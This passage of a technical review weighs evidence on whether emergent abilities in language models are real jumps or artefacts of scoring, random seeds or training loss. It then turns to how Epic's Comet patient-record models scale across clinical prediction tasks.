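"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports a test in which the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained a series of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on small photographs. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with models that classify handwritten characters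 and digits by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly. These networks have roughly a million parameters or fewer, so this kind of jump does not require a large model. The experiments show that a measure can create a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim between drafts. In the first version, they called the choice of measure "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that other abilities may appear abruptly. They also acknowledged that they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, the models behind several of the best-known cases.

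### Jumps that remain on gradual scores

Wei and colleagues reported that performance on some written-answer tasks jumps even on scores that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of these scores change abruptly. One is BLEU, which counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words that a model's text shares with a reference text, and multiplies the four results. If the texts share no four-word sequence, the whole score is zero, so the three words "hello there general" score zero even against an identical reference. The other is ROUGE-L-Sum, which in their simulations falls sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. The jump in French-to-English translation that the survey cites as evidence of real emergence was also measured with BLEU, so it is weak evidence.

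The argument that abrupt gains come from the choice of measure doesn't cover jumps in the loss itself. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points to a task in which models convert text into the International Phonetic Alphabet. Their loss on this task drops suddenly at a certain model size, breaking the earlier trend. Loss is a continuous measure, and the argument's derivation starts from it.

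The derivation's step from the loss on all text to the loss on one task is less secure than it looks. Under the formula, the total loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the exact-match score. GPT-3 got 8% of three-digit sums right with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion, so its loss on a sum must have fallen from about 2.5 to 0.22, a factor of 11, while the model grew by a factor of 13. With the exponent of −0.1 used earlier to illustrate a scaling law, that growth would cut the loss by less than a quarter. Schaeffer and colleagues say they need only a smooth curve, not this particular one. But a curve that falls elevenfold over one step in model size would surprise a forecaster who knew only the overall scaling law.

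*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that average loss can fall smoothly while individual tokens improve in steps, based on more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, fell over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and these drops added up to the familiar power law. The same token improved at almost the same time in runs with different seeds, so the drops were not random. A task that depends on a few related tokens could therefore improve abruptly on any measure.

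*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported abrupt gains but not all, partly because Du and colleagues found jumps that persisted on continuous measures. Other researchers have found that training runs of the same size can split into successes and failures, and changing the measure doesn't remove that split either.

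Some of the older objections are weaker. Wei and colleagues argued that strict marking of final answers cannot explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also improves suddenly. But a step usually takes several tokens, so marking each step simply right or wrong is as strict as marking the final answer that way.

Chain-of-thought prompting is another of Wei's examples, because it makes small models worse and large ones better. Steady improvement at each step can produce this pattern. Suppose a problem needs five steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will finish the chain correctly about 8% of the time, and a direct guess may do better. At 90% per step, the chain succeeds 59% of the time. If direct answers improve more slowly, chain-of-thought prompting overtakes them without any sudden change in the model.

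Of Wei's examples, the hardest for the measurement account to explain is a set of tasks on which performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. If per-token accuracy p rises, p^k also rises for any answer length k, so steady progress in p cannot produce a fall. Something else about the models' answers must be changing.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, lists checks that follow from these arguments. A researcher who suspects emergence should rescore the task on a continuous measure, separate the easy questions from the hard ones, vary the wording of the input, remove the solved examples, and look inside the model for signs of progress before the visible jump. Few of the 137 catalogued abilities have undergone all of these checks.

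### When only a complete answer is useful

Wei accepts that a gradual score can make some jumps disappear, but doubts that this matters. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. The survey makes a similar point about token edit distance. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, when the correct answer is 9724, has only one digit wrong, so it scores well on edit distance, but it is off by 7,000. A prescription with the right drug at ten times the right dose would also score well.

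The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), on Windows on Theory, compares abrupt gains in ability to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's usual jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height gets close to a metre. The post argues that many real tasks are like the hurdle, since a long piece of reasoning fails if any one step fails.

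Schaeffer and colleagues can agree with all of this. They accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they recommend continuous measures for forecasting because these give earlier warning. The remaining disagreement is over whether gradual scores on small models can be used to predict when a strict score on a large model will rise. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that abilities are still unpredictable in this sense, because the Schaeffer paper doesn't explain which measures will jump or when. The hurdle post gives a reason to be pessimistic about such predictions, which is that before a model has solved a complex task, nobody may know how to divide it into simpler parts and track progress on them.

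Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (November 2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, studied a family of language models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the models scored almost nothing until about 10^22 FLOPs, so the scores below that point showed no trend to extrapolate. The researchers then gave the models varying amounts of help. They either showed the models part of a worked solution (its opening, or the whole text with some words hidden) or let a stronger model influence the choice of each word. They still marked the final answer strictly, but with help even weak models scored above zero, and accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model.

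They fitted one formula to these results, predicting accuracy from training compute and the amount of help, then set the help to zero to predict unaided performance. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, the formula came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% scored by a model with a thousand times the compute. An ordinary curve fitted to unaided scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs. Across several model families and three tests, using hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

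This is good evidence that small models can contain information about a coming rise even when their unaided scores are flat. It supports Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that gains are predictable more than their claim that gains are gradual, because the fitted formula itself keeps accuracy flat up to what the researchers call an emergence point and then has it rise. The method also requires correct solutions to the problems, and the most accurate forecast relied on a stronger model that was given the solutions. Testers can therefore use it to forecast a known ability, such as solving school mathematics problems, but not one that nobody has thought to test.

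### Whether a sudden rise is emergence at all

Other critics object to the word "emergence" whatever the measure. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argue that a jump in a test score has little to do with emergence in the scientific sense. A system has emergent properties if a much simpler description can predict its behaviour without the details of its parts. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. The change from one description to the other need not be abrupt.

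An abrupt change is also not enough to show emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing piece, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its performance emergent. Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard for language models than for water, because water molecules are simple and nearly identical, while training adjusts each parameter of a model to fit an enormous body of human text. A skill may just reflect what that text contained. To show emergence, researchers would have to find a compact description inside the network that it uses to solve the task.

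Krakauer and colleagues' example of a possible case of emergence is a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found an internal representation of the board in the model, although nobody had given it one. The example doesn't involve an increase in scale, and Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this case. Another study described the representation as a large bundle of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

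The comparison with freezing water is also weak under a physicist's definition. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology, sociology and computer science, explains that physicists usually identify a new state of matter by a measurable quantity called an order parameter, such as the magnetisation of iron. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for language models. A true discontinuity also exists only in an infinitely large system, so even simulations of ordinary matter need careful analysis to establish that they show a phase transition. The review does find a similarity in unpredictability, because physicists have mostly discovered new states of matter by accident.

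In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) agrees that the argument over measures misses the point but draws the opposite conclusion. Scientists understand exactly what each artificial neuron does, yet they cannot deduce from this that the whole network will recognise a cat. Havlík considers this enough to make the ability emergent, as with other complex systems whose simple parts interact nonlinearly.

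These definitions would classify health models differently. Suppose a patient-record model came to represent the state of a patient's kidneys as a single internal quantity and used it to predict dialysis, drug changes and death. Krakauer and colleagues could count this as emergence even if the model's AUROC had risen only slightly with each increase in size. By Havlík's definition, almost any trained network that does something useful, even a small one, has emergent abilities, so the label gives a hospital no reason to expect a new ability from a larger model.

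## The case that jumps are real but partly random

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from plots of performance against model size, with one trained model at each size. Two groups of researchers used different methods and reached conclusions that fit neither side. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against training loss instead of size and found abrupt gains even when they used gradual scoring. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same model many times, changing only the seed (the random starting point of training), and found that some runs gained an ability while others of the same size did not.

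### A tipping point in training loss

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against training loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise.

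They rescored the two exams on continuous measures to test whether the marking had created the jump. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all had their tipping point at the same loss. On a four-option question, this Brier score is the sum of the squared errors on all four options, so a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Before the tipping point, the score was falling but had not yet dropped below 0.75. That fall need not reflect hidden progress, because a model can bring its score down to 0.75 just by giving less extreme probabilities. Wei and colleagues had noticed this effect in LaMDA's loss, and it may also account for some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score.

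In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also report that performance on MMLU and a test of common sense still jumps when measured by the probability of the correct answer.

Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition copes with abilities turning up in ever smaller models, because longer training lowers the loss at any size. It also gives a formula for the size at which an ability should appear. For a fixed amount of training text, they write the loss as

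L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ and α are positive constants, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes. An ability that appears when the loss falls to η then appears at a size of

N* = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

If L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 1 million and α is 0.1, a tipping point at a loss of 2.2 corresponds to about 1 billion parameters, and one at 2.1 to about 9.5 billion. A small error in the tipping point therefore produces a large error in the predicted model size. If the tipping point were 1.6, which is below L∞, no model of any size would reach it without more training text.

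The 2.2 figure applies only to the text Du and colleagues used, since loss depends on how predictable the training text is and how a model splits it into tokens. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the training data largely determine how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on another task, while size, architecture and training settings matter much less. Du and colleagues do not know why some tests have a tipping point and others improve from the start, though they suspect the tests' difficulty is the reason. One of their steadily improving tests, a reading exam, uses nearly the same question format as MMLU, so learning the format cannot fully explain MMLU's tipping point in their models.

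Loss predicts scores less reliably across a wider range of tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small differences in the experiments could change the pattern. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in the earlier study but improved smoothly in another group's experiments, which gave the models more answer choices.

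### The same model, trained many times

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit sums. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that could add the longer numbers and one of runs that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs generally rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. A researcher who trains only one model per size will usually get a score close to the most common one, and so will see a jump.

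An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and that the chance of success is 10% for a small model, 40% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The average scores are then

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5%

0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 5 = 39%

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 5 = 73%

The averages climb fairly steadily, but no run scores 39%. Someone who trains only one model at each size will see one of these patterns.

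| Scores of the small, medium and large models | Chance of seeing this |
|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 43% |
| 5%, 90%, 90% | 29% |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 11% |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 3% |
| Any pattern in which a larger model does worse | 14% |

Nearly three in four researchers would report a sudden jump, but they would disagree about where it happens. One in seven would see a larger model lose an ability that a smaller one had. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar on a counting task, where average accuracy across all runs fell over some range of model sizes while the average among successful runs kept rising. This might explain the tasks on Wei's list where performance falls and then rises sharply, which the choice of measure could not explain, though the counting models are far smaller than the ones Wei had in mind.

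Exact-match marking might have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens. The clusters remained. This is a problem for the view that better measures will make progress smooth, because a smooth measure doesn't help predict which cluster the next run will fall into.

The result also fits poorly with the view that an ability needs a particular size. There is a minimum, since models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. They did add numbers of familiar length perfectly. Successful runs appeared quite abruptly once models had three layers, but most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that. The size at which a published plot turns upward may therefore be much larger than the smallest size at which a model can have the ability.

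### More relevant data in place of a larger model

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it. They made 80 copies of the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model developed in China, and replaced two of the last components with random numbers that differed from copy to copy. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU's training set.

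When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the copies scored close to 0% on the exam. That is worse than guessing, because these copies did not produce a valid choice. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above 25%. The chance of success rose with the share of relevant data, much as it rose with model size in the addition experiment.

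The split also showed up in the loss on the exam questions, and a statistical test made it very unlikely that the 10% results came from a single cluster (p < 0.001). The distribution of the loss on the training mixture had only one peak, so an engineer watching that loss in these 80 runs would have had no sign that they were about to divide.

The copies mainly gained the ability to answer in the required form, and only some recovered part of Qwen2.5's original knowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning a skill than about learning medicine or law. The comparison of model sizes is also weaker than the comparison of data mixtures. At the 10% mixture, all 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version did about as well as guessing or better, but the researchers trained that version for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two.

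Other work also supports the finding that data can substitute for scale. Snell and colleagues compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differ only in their training text. On MMLU and the common-sense test, the second series began to score above chance at a higher loss than the first, measured on the same outside text. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports benefits from repetition, both when the relevant token appears several times in one input and when the same information recurs across the training data. For a health model, the share of records that bear on a task may matter as much as the total number of records.

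More data does not always lead to the right rule. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, small models learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "The nurse can help" into "Can the nurse help?" A model could learn this by moving either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different results for "The nurse who can swim will help", where the correct question starts with "will". The question examples in training fitted both rules, and the researchers varied the share of other sentences that hinted at the correct rule.

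At a share of 10%, average accuracy on the decisive sentences jumped from near zero to about 80%, but this average again combined two groups of models that had learned different rules. Even when every hinting sentence favoured the correct rule, models trained from some seeds learned the wrong one. Larger models also split. Most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0% by consistently applying the wrong rule, while three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

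### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when an ability appears during training. They used the Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different points in each run.

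In one task, the input lists a series of numbers up to 9 and then repeats it up to 8, so the correct next token is 9. All ten runs learned this at 160 million and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes some runs never did, and the others learned it at widely varying times. Larger models learned earlier on average. In each case the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so the jump appears on a continuous measure too. A harder task was to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Most runs at around 124 million parameters still could not do it.

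The jumps coincided with changes in attention. For each token, a transformer's attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which set how much each one contributes to the prediction. To finish the repeated sequence, the model needs some heads that link each token to the one before it and others that find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. These heads spread their weights almost evenly before the jump and concentrated them on the right tokens afterwards.

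To test whether this was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before the jump and replaced the attention weights of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after it. The earlier model then gained most of the missing ability, so the rest of the network must have been nearly ready, and the delay came from learning where to attend. However, the replacement makes the ability appear at most 1,000 steps earlier in a training run of 143,000, and the researchers chose those heads because replacing them helped most. The experiment identifies what changed last but doesn't explain why that change took so long.

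They used artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In one, each output is 0 if the number of 1s at certain input positions is even and 1 if it is odd. The model has to learn which positions count, and if it misses one, it predicts no better than guessing. With 8 input positions, the models learned every pattern. With 16, they struggled when about half the positions counted. With 32, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except patterns that used one position or all of them. The difficulty roughly follows the number of possible patterns. With 16 positions, there are 16 ways to choose one, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 positions, there are about 601 million ways to choose 16.

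Long inputs made learning harder even when the pattern was simple. In a second task, each new cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. Models learned this quickly when the rows were short but made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the rows were 512 cells long. When the researchers nudged the attention weights towards the relevant cells, the same models learned almost immediately.

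Adding attention heads also helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so a model with more heads has more chances of finding it. If each head had a 5% chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would find the pattern would be 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32. This would explain why the odds of success in Zhao and colleagues' experiments rise with size. Changing the model's design can also improve the odds. On the first artificial task, a design called MLP-Mixer learned about ten times as fast as a transformer, although it did worse on the second.

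### How much chance is left in larger models

The experiments with the clearest splits between seeds use small models, partly reset models or artificial tasks. Tests of ordinary language models with several seeds usually find less variation. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found that average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters, and a larger spread of 1.6 points on a grammar test.

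Stable averages can hide differences on individual questions. In the Pythia runs, two models of the same size trained from different seeds agreed on their answers only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model became able to solve different examples of the same task at different times. A run that learns one item late may learn another early, and a test with hundreds of items averages this out. The multiple-choice results also can't settle whether some seeds gain hard abilities that others don't, because every model scored at chance on four of the eight tests.

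Some abilities improve gradually with scale instead of jumping. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested whether models could identify who did what to whom in a sentence. They froze what each model had learned from general text and trained only its input and output layers on the task. Scores rose from 36.4 to 39.6, 43.6 and 44.7 as models grew from 0.4 million to 57 million parameters. The standard deviation across five seeds was under one point at every size.

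The evidence on larger models conflicts. Wang and colleagues found that the seed had almost no effect on when a token improved. *DreamingGoose* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a model of a different design. With two of the three seeds, the model learned to retrieve information from its input, at steps 6,500 and 11,000. With the third, it had not done so when training stopped at step 16,000. Three runs in an unusual setting prove little, but they suggest that size alone does not remove the effect of the seed.

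Some apparent bad luck in small models may be poor tuning. Before training, developers choose settings such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 16 combinations per size, the scaling law was barely visible, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Someone who trains a few small models with untested settings may therefore mistake bad settings for a missing ability.

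### How far ahead a jump can be forecast

If Zhao and colleagues are right, a full forecast must include both the chance that a run succeeds at a given size and the score of a successful run. Estimating the chance of success takes many runs, and few developers of large models can afford even ten. If a small model has a 10% chance of success on each run, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all fail, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model is too small.

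Snell and colleagues found a cheaper method, though it forecasts only a single tipping point. They fine-tuned small models, which means training them further on solved examples of one task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models rise above chance, and the more examples they get, the weaker the model that manages it. Snell and colleagues describe the score as flat at first and then rising in a straight line:

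score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's training loss, B is the flat starting score, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

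They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted tipping loss was within 0.1 of the true one. On MMLU, the forecasts reached 4.3 times the compute of the strongest model used for fitting, compared with 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on the common-sense test. Van Adrichem and colleagues' later method, which uses hints, had a much longer reach, of a thousandfold.

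An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They predicted that performance would begin to rise once the loss was 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), more than four times as many. They could not check this forecast because no larger Llama 2 model existed.

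The order of events within a training run is easier to predict than the size at which an ability appears. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) covers six model sizes with three seeds each. The step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. But models learned easy tasks before hard ones, and in all 54 cases the same change in a model's internal representations occurred before it learned a hard task.

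Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a similar regularity to predict when an ability would appear. In 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, the ability to copy repeated sequences in an artificial language appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The attention pattern that links each token to the one before it formed about 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted almost exactly the order in which the runs would learn to copy. The loss predicted the order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead. Howe fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on 20 new runs, ten with a wider model and sparser repetition and ten with a different language. In 19 of them, the ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window.

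Howe then designed a language in which the early attention pattern is useful even without copying, and trained ten models that had no way of learning to copy. All ten triggered the warning. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a small improvement in copying at the same time as the attention pattern. This correction was possible only because earlier research had worked out how models copy sequences. The method can't be used for an ability when nobody knows what precedes it.

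## The case that patient-record models improve gradually with scale

The evidence about jumps so far comes from language models and from small networks that researchers built to study jumps. The largest body of evidence from patient records comes from Comet and favours gradual gains. Epic, which makes hospital-record software, developed Comet in 2025 with researchers at Microsoft and Yale. Waxler and colleagues trained it in three sizes, tested it on 78 tasks and found that scores generally rose as the models grew. They also tried to predict the largest model's scores from those of the smaller ones, as a developer would want to do before paying for the next model.

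### What Epic built

Hospitals that use Epic's software can contribute de-identified records to a shared database called Cosmos, which held 16.3 billion encounters from more than 300 million patients in August 2025. Waxler and colleagues kept only adults who had at least two face-to-face encounters within two years, which screened out people who get most of their care elsewhere. That left 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events, or 151 billion tokens. The events include diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results, billed procedures and visits, but not doctors' notes, images or vital signs. The researchers set aside a random tenth of the patients for testing.

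Comet makes predictions as ETHOS does, zero-shot and by counting simulated timelines, usually 20 to 80 per patient. Waxler and colleagues first called the model family CoMET, for Cosmos Medical Event Transformer, and Epic now calls it Curiosity, as in Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026). Epic's *About Cosmos* still refers readers to the Comet paper for the family's methods and early results.

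| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet-S | 62 million | 90 billion | 6.7 × 10^19 | 1,450 |
| Comet-M | 119 million | 160 billion | 2.3 × 10^20 | 1,340 |
| Comet-L | 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1,700 |

The training records contain only 136 billion tokens, so Comet-L went through them more than 12 times.

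### Choosing the size of a model

A fixed amount of compute can train a small model on many tokens or a large model on few. Waxler and colleagues looked for the best compromise with a method that DeepMind's researchers had used for Chinchilla. At each of four fixed levels of compute, they trained models of different sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens. Across the experiment, model sizes ranged from 2 million to 1 billion parameters.

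A model that is too small for its budget cannot capture all the patterns in the data, and one that is too large sees too few tokens to set its parameters well. Loss is therefore high at both ends and lowest somewhere in between. For each budget, the researchers plotted loss against the logarithm of model size, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the best size. They found the best number of tokens in the same way. They then fitted power laws to the four best sizes and the four best token counts:

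N_opt = A × C^0.520

D_opt = B × C^0.512

Here N_opt is the best number of parameters, D_opt is the best number of training tokens, C is the compute, and A and B are fitted constants. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the exponents must sum to about 1. Comet-L used 209 times the compute of Comet-S and has 16 times the parameters, consistent with the first formula.

The exponents are close to the 0.49 and 0.51 reported for language, but patient-record models are trained on far more data per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and the largest GPT-3 on fewer than 2. Waxler and colleagues estimated that the best ratio for patient records is about 1,000, close to what Zhang and colleagues found in the much smaller MIMIC-IV database, and they trained their own three models on rather more. The ratio may be higher than for language because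 a token in a patient's record carries less information than a token of text, since it comes from a much smaller vocabulary and often repeats information already there.

Loss changed smoothly across all these runs. As the language-model research showed, this does not guarantee smooth progress on any particular task.

### Scores on individual tasks

For comparison, Waxler and colleagues trained separate models for each task on up to 5 million labelled patient histories. The strongest was usually XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The table shows selected results, with the best of these task-specific models in the last column.

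| Task | Measure | Comet-S | Comet-M | Comet-L | Best task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Worsening of existing heart failure, 2 years | AUROC | 0.767 | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| Kidney disease from stage 3 to 4 or worse in diabetes, 3 years | AUROC | 0.740 | 0.775 | 0.813 | 0.799 |
| Stroke in patients treated for hyperlipidaemia, 1 year | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.855 |
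| New dementia, 2 years | AUROC | 0.893 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.933 |
| New dementia, 2 years | PR-AUC | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.106 |
| New heart attack, 2 years | AUROC | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.801 | 0.852 |
| New heart attack, 2 years | PR-AUC | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| Length of hospital stay | Average error in days (lower is better) | 3.09 | 3.01 | 2.85 | 3.34 |

Readmission AUROC rose by 0.060 per tenfold increase in parameters over the first step in model size and by 0.051 over the second. The score seems to jump at the largest size because the increase in parameters from Comet-M to Comet-L is much larger than the one before it.

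Other tasks show the same steady improvement. Waxler and colleagues tested 32 predictions, mostly of complications, for patients with diabetes, hypertension or hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats, such as cholesterol). Comet-L beat Comet-S on all 32 and Comet-M on 31. The larger models also simulated more coherent records. Comet builds each diagnosis code from up to three tokens, so it can produce codes that don't exist. The share of its diagnoses with such codes fell from 0.057% in Comet-S to 0.029% in Comet-M and 0.011% in Comet-L.

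How Comet compares with the task-specific models depends on the task. For hyperlipidaemia patients, Comet-L's AUROC was 0.007 to 0.046 lower on all eight outcomes, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why. The outcome may matter more than the condition. The widest gaps in this group were for heart attack and stroke, and Comet-L was also level or worse on all four predictions of heart attack and stroke for hypertension patients. Comet-L was also weaker at predicting laboratory values. Its average error in predicting HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, three months ahead was 1.21 percentage points, against 1.05 for the task-specific model. Comet sorts laboratory results into deciles, which may be too coarse for this.

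The comparison is hardest to interpret for new disease. Comet-L beat the task-specific models on all six diseases by PR-AUC, but only on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) by AUROC. Waxler and colleagues prefer PR-AUC because fewer than 1.5% of patients developed any of the diseases, the argument that McDermott and colleagues dispute. The PR-AUC scores also depend on very few patients. The researchers added extra people who fell ill to each test sample, then weighted them down to their true share. For alcohol use disorder, 9.3% of the sample but only 0.3% of the population became ill, so one wrongly flagged patient counts roughly as much as 34 correctly flagged ones. This may be why the PR-AUC for new asthma rose from 0.030 to 0.083 and then fell to 0.065 as the model grew.

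Comet's lead was much wider in the tests of differential diagnosis, where it had to tell apart patients with similar symptoms. For pancreatic cancer, Comet-L reached an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.481 for the task-specific model. But the researchers had trained the task-specific models on a broader mix of patients and tested them within a narrow group of liver, pancreas and gallbladder diseases. They also acknowledge that Comet's predictions may partly reflect tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected the disease.

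Counting the tasks on which Comet beats a task-specific model can show a sudden jump even when its scores rise gradually. On 14 prediction tasks for patients with diabetes, Comet-S won on 4, Comet-M on 4 and Comet-L on 10, while their average AUROCs were 0.788, 0.806 and 0.827. The count jumped because a win is all-or-nothing, and many of Comet-M's near misses became narrow wins for Comet-L.

A few scores fell between Comet-S and Comet-M, including those for two of the four stroke predictions and for systemic sclerosis, a rare disease of connective tissue. The drops were 0.02 or less, and all three scores recovered at the largest size, so chance is a likely explanation.

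### S-shaped curves and emergence

Waxler and colleagues also plotted scores against training loss, as Du and colleagues had done for language models. They used the three finished models and earlier checkpoints from the training of Comet-S and Comet-M, and tested them on the diabetes predictions, readmission and the simulation of single hospital visits. For nearly every task the scores followed an S-shaped curve as loss fell. They rose slowly, then faster, then slowly again. A curve of this kind has the form

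score = F + (M − F) / (1 + e^(k × (L − L*)))

where L is the training loss, F is the lowest score, M is the highest, k is the steepness, and L* is the turning point, the loss at which the score is halfway up. Both the steepness and the turning point differed from task to task.

Whether such a curve counts as emergence depends on its steepness and on where the tested models lie along it. Suppose a task's AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as loss falls, with a turning point at a loss of 1.0, and three models have losses of 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9. If the steepness k is 10, they score 0.51, 0.58 and 0.72, so the rise is already visible in the second model. If k is 100, they score 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, and nobody could predict from the first two scores when the rise would come. Wei and colleagues would call the ability emergent only in the second case.

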